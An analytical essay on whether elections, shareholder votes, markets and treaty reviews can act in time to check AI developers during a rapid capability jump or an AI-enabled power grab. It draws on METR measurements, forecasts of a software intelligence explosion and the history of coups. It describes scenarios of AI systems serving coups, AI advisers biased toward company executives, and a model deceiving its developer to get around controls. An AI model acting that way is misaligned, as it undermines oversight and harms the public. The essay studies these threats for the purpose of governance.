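# Can Elections, Shareholder Votes, Markets and Treaty Reviews Act in Time to Check Fast-Moving AI?

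## The four channels and the argument that they are too slow

A few organisations control the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An *AI holder* is the company, government or small group that decides who may use one of these systems. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, is one. It trained a model called Claude Mythos to be good at software engineering, found that it was also exceptionally good at hacking, and reportedly kept it from wide release for that reason. The US government is another. As far as Tom Davidson knew in 2026, it was the only government with direct access to Mythos, and it was considering whether to restrict models with such hacking abilities. Davidson, who studies advanced AI at the research organisation Forethought, gave this account in an interview with Selcuk Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench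 Authoritarian Power*.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, by the political scientist Mark Bovens, gives the standard definition of accountability. An actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* stresses that the people judging need information and the ability to sanction. An *accountability channel* is a route by which others can learn what a holder does, judge it, and penalise or remove the holder.

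Who sits in the forum also matters. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane 2005) distinguishes a "participation" model, in which the people affected by a decision judge it, from a "delegation" model, in which the people who handed over the power judge how it is used. A translator in Kenya who loses work to an American company's AI has a claim under the participation model but not under the delegation model, because the translator has no vote in US elections and no shares in the company.

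Four channels bear on AI holders in different ways.

Elections usually take place on dates set by law. In the United States, voters elect the House of Representatives every two years and a president every four. They can remove a government, but they can influence a company only through the laws and regulators that elected politicians put in place.

Shareholders vote at a company's annual meeting and occasionally at special ones. They elect the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders' power depends on who owns the voting shares, since a founder may own enough to outvote everyone else.

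In markets, investors, lenders and customers can act on any working day. They can push down a holder's share price, raise the interest it pays (governments borrow too) or take their business elsewhere, but they cannot dismiss anyone.

In a treaty review, member governments meet to examine how members are keeping to the treaty. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty do this every five years. Governments in a review can criticise a member, agree on tighter rules or retaliate, but these actions affect a company only through its own government.

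### Jumps and grabs

A *capability jump* is a rise in AI ability within months that would have taken years at the earlier pace. People who expect one usually have an intelligence explosion in mind. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described this to its interview participants as AI quickly developing more advanced AI, which then does the same, faster and better, until the growth passes human comprehension. A capability jump requires less. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) consider a case in which the first AI researchers double the performance of the next generation, which then improves its successor by only a factor of 1.5. Progress soon levels off, but a few years of work could still happen in a few months.

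A *power grab* is an illegitimate gain of power after which the channels can no longer remove the holder. Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, describes the AI version in *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Someone uses AI to seize control of existing institutions, and the AI systems do work that once required willing soldiers and officials.

A jump and a grab can each happen without the other. A company that finds a much better training method and uses the result to speed up drug research has made a jump, but it has broken no law and may have done a lot of good. In an example of a grab from Hadshar's interview with 80,000 Hours, a head of state pushes for government and military AI that is loyal to the head of state personally, and later cancels the next election. That takes a lot of automation, but the automation could have arrived at an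 ordinary pace. Hadshar adds that much depends on how strong the country's institutions were beforehand.

In her invented scenario for the United States, in the 80,000 Hours article, an AI company gains power without a coup. It sets off an intelligence explosion in 2029 and wins seats on a government council that directs all American AI development. By 2035 its executives steer every major decision through AI advisers biased in their favor. Voters would have had plenty of time to respond, with congressional elections in 2030, 2032 and 2034 and a presidential election in 2032. They do nothing because their news and advice pass through systems that the same executives control. More frequent elections would not fix this, because the problem is the information voters get.

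### Asymmetric acceleration

The argument about speed starts from a thought experiment by MacAskill and Moorhouse, who imagine everything that people discovered, built and decided between 1925 and 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. In that version, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis takes 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy decides how to answer the Soviet ultimatum in 20 minutes. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced into 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

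The problem is what MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up while people still think, talk and learn at the old rate and many institutions keep their old schedules. If everything ran ten times faster, people included, the same events would follow one another with shorter gaps, and there would be no problem. They also compare the situation to a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

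MacAskill and Moorhouse give the American approval of the first COVID vaccine as an example of a slow schedule. The Food and Drug Administration must announce an advisory committee meeting at least 15 days ahead, and the key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine came almost a month after the company announced its trial results. They say only that the rule is "possibly" the reason. It could account for about half of the wait at most, so something else was slow as well. Still, the agency took this long while trying to hurry in an obvious emergency.

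By the same arithmetic, if technology moved ten times faster, a four-year presidential term would contain forty years' worth of change at today's pace. The year between annual shareholder meetings would contain ten years' worth, and the five years between treaty reviews would contain fifty. Between daily market openings, there would be ten days' worth of change instead of one.

The comparison is incomplete, though, because MacAskill and Moorhouse argue only that technology would speed up, and unevenly, with mathematics and computer science well ahead of fields that wait on slow experiments. Whether political events would also speed up is a separate question. Davidson told Gultasli that crises might speed up about as much as the technology, perhaps tenfold, but added that he could not fully defend the argument there. If AI improves ten times faster but taking over a country still takes as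 long as it used to, the waits built into existing calendars matter much less than the arithmetic suggests.

### The argument in four premises

Put in its strictest form, the argument that the channels are too slow runs like this:

1. A capability jump or a power grab could be complete within months.
2. The response time of each channel, meaning the time from the start of the change until the channel's decision takes effect, is longer than that.
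3. After the point of no return, the moment beyond which no channel can reverse what the holder has done, no penalty works.
4. The prospect of a later penalty does not restrain the holder beforehand.

Therefore nobody can rely on the four channels to check an AI holder.

The conclusion depends on all four, so it fails if even one channel can act in time, or if the threat of using one works in advance. Davidson, MacAskill and Hadshar come closest to holding this view, but the argument as stated here is a reconstruction, and each of them commits more firmly to some premises than to others.

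On premise 1, Davidson puts the chance of an intelligence explosion within five years at around 50%, and thinks that better algorithms alone might compress ten years of progress into one, possibly without outsiders knowing. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of technological progress within a decade is likely. Both scenarios amount to ten years of progress per year, so four years' worth would take about five months, which would be a capability jump by any reasonable standard. These estimates are weaker evidence about power grabs, although MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people seeking power could entrench themselves partway through an intelligence explosion, using AI of only intermediate ability.

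Many people doubt this premise. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers how likely it was that technological progress would become more than ten times faster in under five years if AI did nearly all research. The typical answer was 41–60%. Across three related questions, the median participant thought a rapid acceleration was a substantial possibility but did not expect one. The survey is nearly three years old, a long time in this field, though answers had changed little between 2016 and the survey. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves allow that progress could stall. Hadshar lists similar doubts in the 80,000 Hours article, including that the feedback from AI research into better AI may be weak, in which case no developer would get far enough ahead to overpower the rest.

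Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, raised a more practical objection. Qureshi asked how anyone could fill a military with disloyal AI before somebody noticed, since armies buy new technology slowly, existing suppliers resist newcomers, and officers distrust what they do not understand. Hadshar answered that competition can speed up adoption, as it did with the Manhattan Project. But by her own count that project took four or five years, at least as long as a presidential term. Her better replies were that slow adoption can suddenly become fast, before anyone has learned how to vet the systems, and that a coup may need only a small part of the armed forces.

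Premise 2 looks strongest for elections and treaties. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that terms of office last years, that chief executives typically stay about as long, and that finding a replacement can take months or years. New treaties can take years to negotiate, and they doubt that even superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) would necessarily make negotiations much faster. Hadshar writes that very fast progress could make election cycles too slow to have much influence. Davidson attributes the slowness to "human bureaucratic timescales", citing a gridlocked US Congress, and hopes that democracies can use AI to move faster.

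The premise that these channels are too slow covers all four, but markets can react in hours. To defend it, someone would have to argue that markets react quickly but too weakly to stop a determined holder of power, which is a claim about strength. Speed and strength need separate treatment. The tables accompanying Grant and Keohane's article rate how strongly accountability constrains each kind of power-wielder, and they place multilateral organisations under strong constraints. Hadshar also names a possible exception on the political side, arguing that voters, civil society and the media will fight hard to keep their power, and that existing institutions in places like the United States may be enough if people can tell what is going on.

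Premise 3 is close to true by definition, because a point of no return is the moment after which nothing can undo what was done. The open questions are whether such a moment exists for a given holder and when it comes. Hadshar gives two reasons to expect one. Once AI does the work and the fighting, citizens can no longer resist by withholding labour or using force, and AI systems could go on serving a dictator's aims after the dictator dies. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that more capable AI developed later would not help, because the people who had taken power would control it.

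The premise is much weaker when a company leaps ahead of its rivals lawfully. Davidson compares this case to social media, which spread over one or two decades. Many people think governments responded to it too late and too feebly, but the public could still argue about it and governments could still respond. The same is true of a company that has leapt ahead, as long as courts and elected governments can make it obey. A slow channel will act late, and the delay may do a lot of damage, but the channel can still act.

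Premise 4 has the least argument behind it. *Anticipatory restraint* is good conduct now because the holder expects others to judge it later. The clearest reason to think it would fade comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument about bargaining between the United States and China. While neither country knows who will reach superintelligence first, each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power afterwards to a 20% chance of all of it, so they could agree to share. Once one has won, it has no reason to share. Similarly, penalties that would restrain a holder while it might still lose should matter little to it once it is sure of winning.

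Davidson, who accepts most of the rest, counts on some restraint of this kind. He told Gultasli that the measure he most firmly supports is transparency about how companies train and test their systems, partly because it could work without heavy regulation. Governments could decline to buy from a company that looked unsafe, and its reputation would suffer. But in the same interview he described companies that might keep their best systems in-house to build still better ones, and such a company would have less to fear from losing customers.

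## How fast AI moves and when outsiders find out

People arguing about fast AI often mix up three speeds. Companies make decisions about their models within days or weeks. The measured abilities of those models have grown severalfold each year. The capability jumps in the first premise are forecasts, based partly on these measurements and partly on guesses about what will happen once AI systems do the research.

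A developer decides whether to start a training run (the long computation that produces a model), whether to let its own staff use the result, and whether to release it. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". Those people work for OpenAI, and nothing technical prevents them from deciding in a single meeting. Outsiders get little time to form a view. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had ten business days to run its own tests. Otherwise it relied mainly on benchmark scores, written answers and an interview that Anthropic provided.

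### How METR measures growth

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly from software engineering and machine learning, and measure how long each takes a human expert. Then they run an AI system on the tasks and work out the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A system with a time horizon of five hours has an even chance of succeeding at tasks like METR's that take an expert about five hours. This does not mean that it can do whatever a person does in five hours.

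This length doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, according to Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The doubling time reported since METR's update of 20 November is about 3.6 months, though Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, gives four months. Doubling every 3.6 months means growth of about tenfold a year, compared with a bit under fourfold at the older pace.

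In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon of any AI model, at about five hours. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted then that the longest would reach around 24 hours by the end of the year, with a low case of 15 hours and a high case of 40. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and Cotra already thought her forecast was much too conservative.

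But the 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about twelve times the bottom, and at a doubling every 3.6 months, a twelvefold rise takes about thirteen months. So METR could not measure one of the leading models to within a year's progress. The cause is a shortage of hard tasks. Even after METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, relatively few of the tasks were beyond the newest models. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR's best judgement was that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend and probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

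*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in its November update, and models did poorly on the open-ended ones. Asked to design new tests of AI systems, they did not produce one that METR's staff considered useful. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason, according to Newsroom America, is that developers improve models by rewarding them for correct answers. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but badly when success is vague or takes months to show, as in choosing a new research direction. People who do AI research choose directions all the time, so this weakness matters a lot for any forecast in which AI takes over the research.

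### Progress inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Time horizons mostly describe models that the public can use. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR looked at non-public models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for a little over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

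They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They were quite uncertain, and wrote that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not surprise them.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale so that people can compare models over time. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the same data in other reasonable ways, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that the figure may have dropped to 1.4 because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, in which case some of the acceleration is not real, or because Anthropic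 tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025, when the speed-up began. It also reported that AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Ben Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

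If AI progress doubles in speed, two years of progress still take twelve months. That is long enough for an annual shareholder meeting and a good part of a congressional term, so a doubling is not yet a capability jump in the sense used here. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worries about how much faster the researchers must already be working to produce a doubling. She reasons roughly that capability grows through more computing power and better software. If computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve more than twice as fast for the total to double, and she takes a figure of two to three times. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If they matter about equally, the labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. The easy discoveries also run out sooner, which raises the requirement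 to perhaps ten times.

Cotra notes that a tenfold speed-up is close to the twelvefold one that Anthropic's staff informally report, but that match is weak evidence. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and pointed to its own research on how badly people estimate such speed-ups. The squaring step also depends on labour and experiments mattering equally. If Cotra had assumed that labour matters more, the required speed-up would be smaller.

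OpenAI published a different kind of figure on 18 November. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which has the same main title as the September report, includes estimates of how often its agents (AI systems that carry out a task by themselves) finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the numbers:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
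|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Efosa Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents, and that OpenAI still calls humans central to the work.

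In October the agents did better on tasks that take a person four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could finish about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled within seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's trend from 2019 to 2025, though the agents started from a much lower level. In October they still failed at more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours, while METR had credited Opus 4.6 with a time horizon of about 12 hours in the winter.

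### A model of a software intelligence explosion

Fitting ten years of progress into one would take more than a doubled rate or a 46% success rate. Each speedup would have to cause further speedups. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, tries to quantify this. A *software intelligence explosion* is an intelligence explosion driven by better AI software alone, without more computer chips.

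The model begins on the day a company fully automates its research. Davidson and Houlden define this as replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which multiplies research labour by 900. From then on, better AI supplies more research labour, which improves the software and so makes the AI better still. The computing power for experiments stays fixed.

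The results depend mainly on three quantities. The first is the initial speed-up, which is how much faster software improves as soon as the automated researchers start work, compared with 2020 to 2024. Davidson and Houlden estimate it at between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. They base this on surveys of AI researchers, a simple economic model and estimates of particular gains, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments.

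The returns to research, written $r$, determine whether progress then speeds up or slows down. Each time the software doubles in quality, the next doubling takes longer or shorter according to

$$\text{next doubling time} = \text{last doubling time} \times 2^{\beta - \lambda\alpha}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, $\lambda$ measures how much is lost when many researchers work side by side, and $\alpha$ is the weight of labour relative to experiments. The returns are $r = \lambda\alpha/\beta$. If $r$ is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling comes sooner than the one before. If $r$ is below 1, progress slows. Davidson and Houlden estimate that $r$ is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and they think progress is about 60% likely to accelerate at first.

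The last quantity is how far software can improve before it reaches the limit of its efficiency. They estimate this at 6 to 16 factors of ten, or about 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. In the model, $r$ falls by a fixed amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit.

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled in quality every three months. At the middle values, an eightfold speed-up cuts that to about eleven days. If the limit is ten factors of ten away, about 33 doublings remain, and $r$ falls from 1.2 by a little under 0.04 with each one. It drops below 1 after five or six doublings, roughly two months in. After that, each doubling takes longer than the last, though software still improves much faster than it does today. So in a middling run, most of the acceleration comes from the large initial speed-up, and the runaway feedback is brief. The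 very fast outcomes require $r$ to start well above 1 and the limit to be far off.

Running the model many times with values drawn from these ranges gave the following chances:

| Progress achieved by software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

A "year" here means a year of total AI progress at the recent rate. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so three years of total progress from software alone requires six years of software progress. For scale, about three years separated GPT-2, released in 2019, from the first ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden rule out thirty years of progress in one year unless someone finds a radically new method.

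They call the model extremely basic and a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". Their estimate of the distance to the limit is largely guesswork. They also assume smooth trends, so the model leaves out both a sudden breakthrough and a stall soon after automation. The model keeps computing power fixed, which makes the results conservative because in practice companies would keep buying chips.

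The 60% figure applies only once a company has fully automated its research, and doesn't measure how likely that is. How soon it could happen is disputed, but leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, according to a joint statement backed by the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, among others, and reprinted by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

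The second assumption is that nobody pauses to understand what is happening, check that it is safe or assess the legal risk. The scenario therefore describes how fast a company could go if it wanted to, and a company that stopped to have each new model tested would go more slowly. The forecasts aren't evidence that accountability would fail, since Davidson and Houlden leave accountability out from the start.

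The Anthropic assessment is relevant to the initial speed-up. By Cotra's reasoning, Anthropic's software is already improving two to three times as fast as it did before, even though people are still in charge and AI can't yet do the most important work unaided. If so, the lowest speed-ups in Davidson and Houlden's range look too low, since they are meant for full automation. The comparison is loose because the baselines differ, and it no longer holds if the true acceleration is closer to 1.4 times.

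### Reasons to expect slower progress

The most detailed objection to all these curves comes from the writer Ramez Naam (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. Naam measures the length of task an AI can complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual one. Extrapolating METR's chart to the companies' own models gives task lengths 33 times those OpenAI observes and 41 times those Google observes. For the best models as of 1 September, the extrapolated figure was 26.7 hours. By Naam's ratios, the real figures were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

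Naam blames the benchmarks. Testers need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so they end up with tasks that are tidier than real work. METR's results on judgement are consistent with this view.

This is a good argument against reading time horizons literally, but a weaker one against the claim that AI is speeding up research. An agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher a lot of work if its results are quick to check, and the 80% standard leaves out the progress OpenAI's agents made on longer tasks at lower success rates. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is also a reconstruction from index scores, not a direct METR measurement. His data come from OpenAI and Google, while the strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. He raises this point himself and complains, fairly, that Anthropic has published too little for anyone to make the comparison.

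The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the speed for a different reason. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI methods may improve quickly but argue that the effects on the economy and society will take decades. Someone has to turn each method into a product, and then people and organisations have to rearrange their work around it, which they do slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by METR's results on open-ended tasks. James Pethokoukis (2026) made a similar point in May, when a new METR record for Claude Mythos Preview was attracting attention. In *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, he argued that a record alone would not persuade American companies to hand control to AI.

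Slow adoption is a strong reason to doubt that a whole economy could change in a year, but a much weaker reason to doubt rapid change inside an AI company. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, and their use has grown faster than that of other teams there. A software intelligence explosion as Davidson and Houlden describe it could happen even if no hospital or bank adopted anything. The sceptics may well be right about the wider economy while the fast forecasts are right about a few laboratories. In that case, outsiders would see little change in daily life to warn them.

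### The notice lag

The *notice lag* is the delay before the people who run a channel learn that there is a jump to respond to. AI research at Anthropic now provides an example with known dates.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August and covered the company's models as of 15 July. Zvi Mowshowitz remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a one-month gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, 113 days after the 15 July cutoff. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold for automated research.

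If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, 113 days is long enough for one full doubling. Davidson and Houlden give a 40% chance that, after full automation, three or more years of progress would happen in four months, which is only about nine days longer. If such a jump began on the date a risk report covers, and the public learned of it as slowly as it learned of METR's doubts, the jump would be nearly over when the news arrived.

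The public had some information during the 113 days, because Anthropic's August report described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Markus Brinsa (2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Readers of the public report alone could not know how close Anthropic's estimate was to two, or how unsure the company was that the true figure was below it.

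By Cotra's account, Anthropic's own safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, reading METR's assessment, thought it already had. If she was right, the company's warning to investors was out of date by the week it came out.

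Most of the evidence remains secret. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative because the information could speed up other AI developers. That concern is sensible, and it is hard to see how to meet it while letting the public check the finding. METR was able to say openly that it had found more than it could show, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe.

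Unreleased models make the lag worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one step up with Claude Mythos. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI.) The acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. The August report covered one of these, which Anthropic called Model 2. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for the company's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests several innocent reasons why Anthropic might have kept it in-house, such as its being specialised for internal work, but also that it may have been too capable to release safely.

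METR's earlier review, from May, is a useful comparison because it covered a public model. Anthropic had argued in its February report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR found the argument inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". But METR accepted the conclusion, because by then it had its own test results and nobody had reported the model automating a key field. The absence of such reports is reassuring only if the model has been released. If a company keeps its best system to itself, outsiders can't learn from users' failures or successes and must rely mostly on the company's own report.

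Even for public models, METR may publish its figures some time after a release or skip a release entirely because its capacity is limited, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Nearly all of the delay comes before publication, since news of a finding spreads quickly. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) carried the Associated Press story on the day METR published.

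### What the reporting laws cover

Two American states have passed laws requiring large AI developers to report safety incidents by a deadline. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days from the discovery of a "critical safety incident". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours.

Neither deadline would have shortened the 113 days, because both run from an incident. Under the California law, incidents include, for instance, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a developer's loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that points to a materially higher risk of catastrophe. None of these covers a model that has become much better at AI research but has harmed nobody, or a company's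 decision to use such a model only internally.

A second, slower requirement in California comes closer. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Officials could learn of a jump this way, but the summaries do not go to voters or shareholders, and three months is most of a doubling period at the current rate. Developers also write the assessments themselves.

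That last weakness applies to the incident reports too, since they depend on the developer to come forward. A company whose executives were using a secret jump in AI capability to gain power would have a strong reason not to file. The laws also apply only to companies, so a government that ran such a system itself would not have to report it.

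## How long a power grab takes

People who plan to seize power have always had reasons to keep quiet, and planning has usually taken them much longer than acting. A power grab has three stages. In *preparation*, someone gathers the supporters, weapons or legal powers they need. In *execution*, they take control. In *consolidation*, they get rid of whoever could still remove them, and the point of no return comes somewhere in this stage. Preparation is usually easy to undo, because the police can arrest the plotters, but undoing a finished consolidation has sometimes taken a world war.

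### Military coups

Soldiers who try to overthrow a government usually succeed or fail within days. In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the U.S. Naval War College, explains why, using a database of all known coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and hundreds of hours of interviews about seven attempts in Ghana. Singh thinks coups are coordination games, which Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains as situations where each person has an incentive to do what the others are doing. Other scholars had compared coups to battles, which the stronger side wins, or to elections, which the more popular side wins. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed had backed the side they expected to win, whatever they thought of its politics, because they did not want to lose soldiers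 for a lost cause.

Plotters seize a broadcasting station early and announce that they have already won. If enough officers believe this, they fall into line and make it true. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson describes a version of this that Singh found to be common. The plotters call the top commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone there supports the coup, and wait. Nobody objects, so each commander concludes that the others support it. A tenth of an army can win this way because the other nine-tenths cannot safely find out that they all disagree.

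Beliefs like these can change in an evening and then change back. Turkish soldiers moved into Ankara and Istanbul on 15 July 2016, President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and by morning the coup was over, as DW's *Coup failure* (2016) recounts. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers occupied much of the city centre, but the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt, and the officers' soldiers deserted on the third and fourth days. The coup that deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed after three days. Singh told On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers’ Handbook* that the stronger the plotters are, the quicker and less bloody the coup.

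Researchers' definitions of a successful coup reflect how quickly coups happen. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, count a coup as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. They admit the number is somewhat arbitrary, but many other researchers use it too.

Preparing a coup takes much longer than carrying it out, and the length of the preparation is hard to measure. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh said that some officers he interviewed had told him convincingly that they acted because an elected leader was becoming less democratic. He later learned that they had been plotting, or at least entertaining the idea, years earlier. Powell and Thyne leave plots out of their data because newspapers miss many real ones and governments invent others as an excuse for repression. Rich,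 long-established democracies hardly ever have successful coups. Singh suggests that their institutions may catch plots early, but adds that nobody knows whether this is the reason.

Coup leaders who hold power past the first week can still lose it. Lieutenant Colonel Damiba took power in Burkina Faso in January 2022, and other officers ousted him eight months later. In Ghana, soldiers once handed power back to civilians because so many people were unhappy with their rule. Neither change came through a scheduled vote. Freedom House's *Even When Coups Fail, the Effects Often Linger for Years* (2016) finds that even when a coup fails, democratic conditions usually stay worse long after the soldiers return to barracks.

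### Takeovers by people already in office

In a *self-coup*, or executive coup, a sitting leader removes the courts, parliament and other checks on their power, which needs no military force at first. Powell and Thyne excluded 52 of these from their data, so we can't draw conclusions about them from the seven-day rule. They matter more for the AI case, though, because Davidson thinks mature democracies are fairly safe from military coups but much less safe from self-coups.

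The fastest well-known example is Germany. President Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. After a fire at the parliament building on 27 February, the government suspended civil liberties, and the police arrested Communists in large numbers. On 23 March, 52 days after Hitler's appointment, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let his cabinet make laws without parliament's approval.

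Germany also held a national election during those 52 days, on 5 March. The Nazis' opponents could not campaign freely. The Nazis won about 44% of the vote and needed a smaller nationalist party for a majority. Voters therefore had a chance to act during this period, but the election did not stop Hitler. His preparation had also been long and public. He had tried to seize power by force in 1923, and his party had been the largest in parliament since July 1932.

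Germany's point of no return is harder to date. Hindenburg could legally have dismissed Hitler until his own death in August 1934, eighteen months after appointing him. After that, no institution inside Germany had the power to remove Hitler, and he ruled until the Allied armies arrived in 1945.

Alberto Fujimori had been president of Peru for about twenty months when, on the evening of 5 April 1992, he announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and reorganising the courts. Soldiers surrounded both. The takeover took one night. Most Peruvians approved, but foreign governments objected, and under their pressure he held elections for a new congress that November. A new constitution followed in 1993. Fujimori stayed in office until November 2000, when he fled to Japan during a corruption scandal and Congress removed him. He had weakened the checks on his power for more than eight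 years but never fully escaped them. By contrast, South Korea's parliament voted down its president's martial law within hours in December 2024.

Hugo Chávez attempted a military coup in Venezuela in 1992, failed and went to prison. He then won the presidency in an election in 1998. Davidson uses Venezuela as the clearest case of a complete executive coup. It had been a healthy democracy for decades, and by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian, though Davidson adds that nobody can name the day it changed.

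### Hungary, 2010 to 2026

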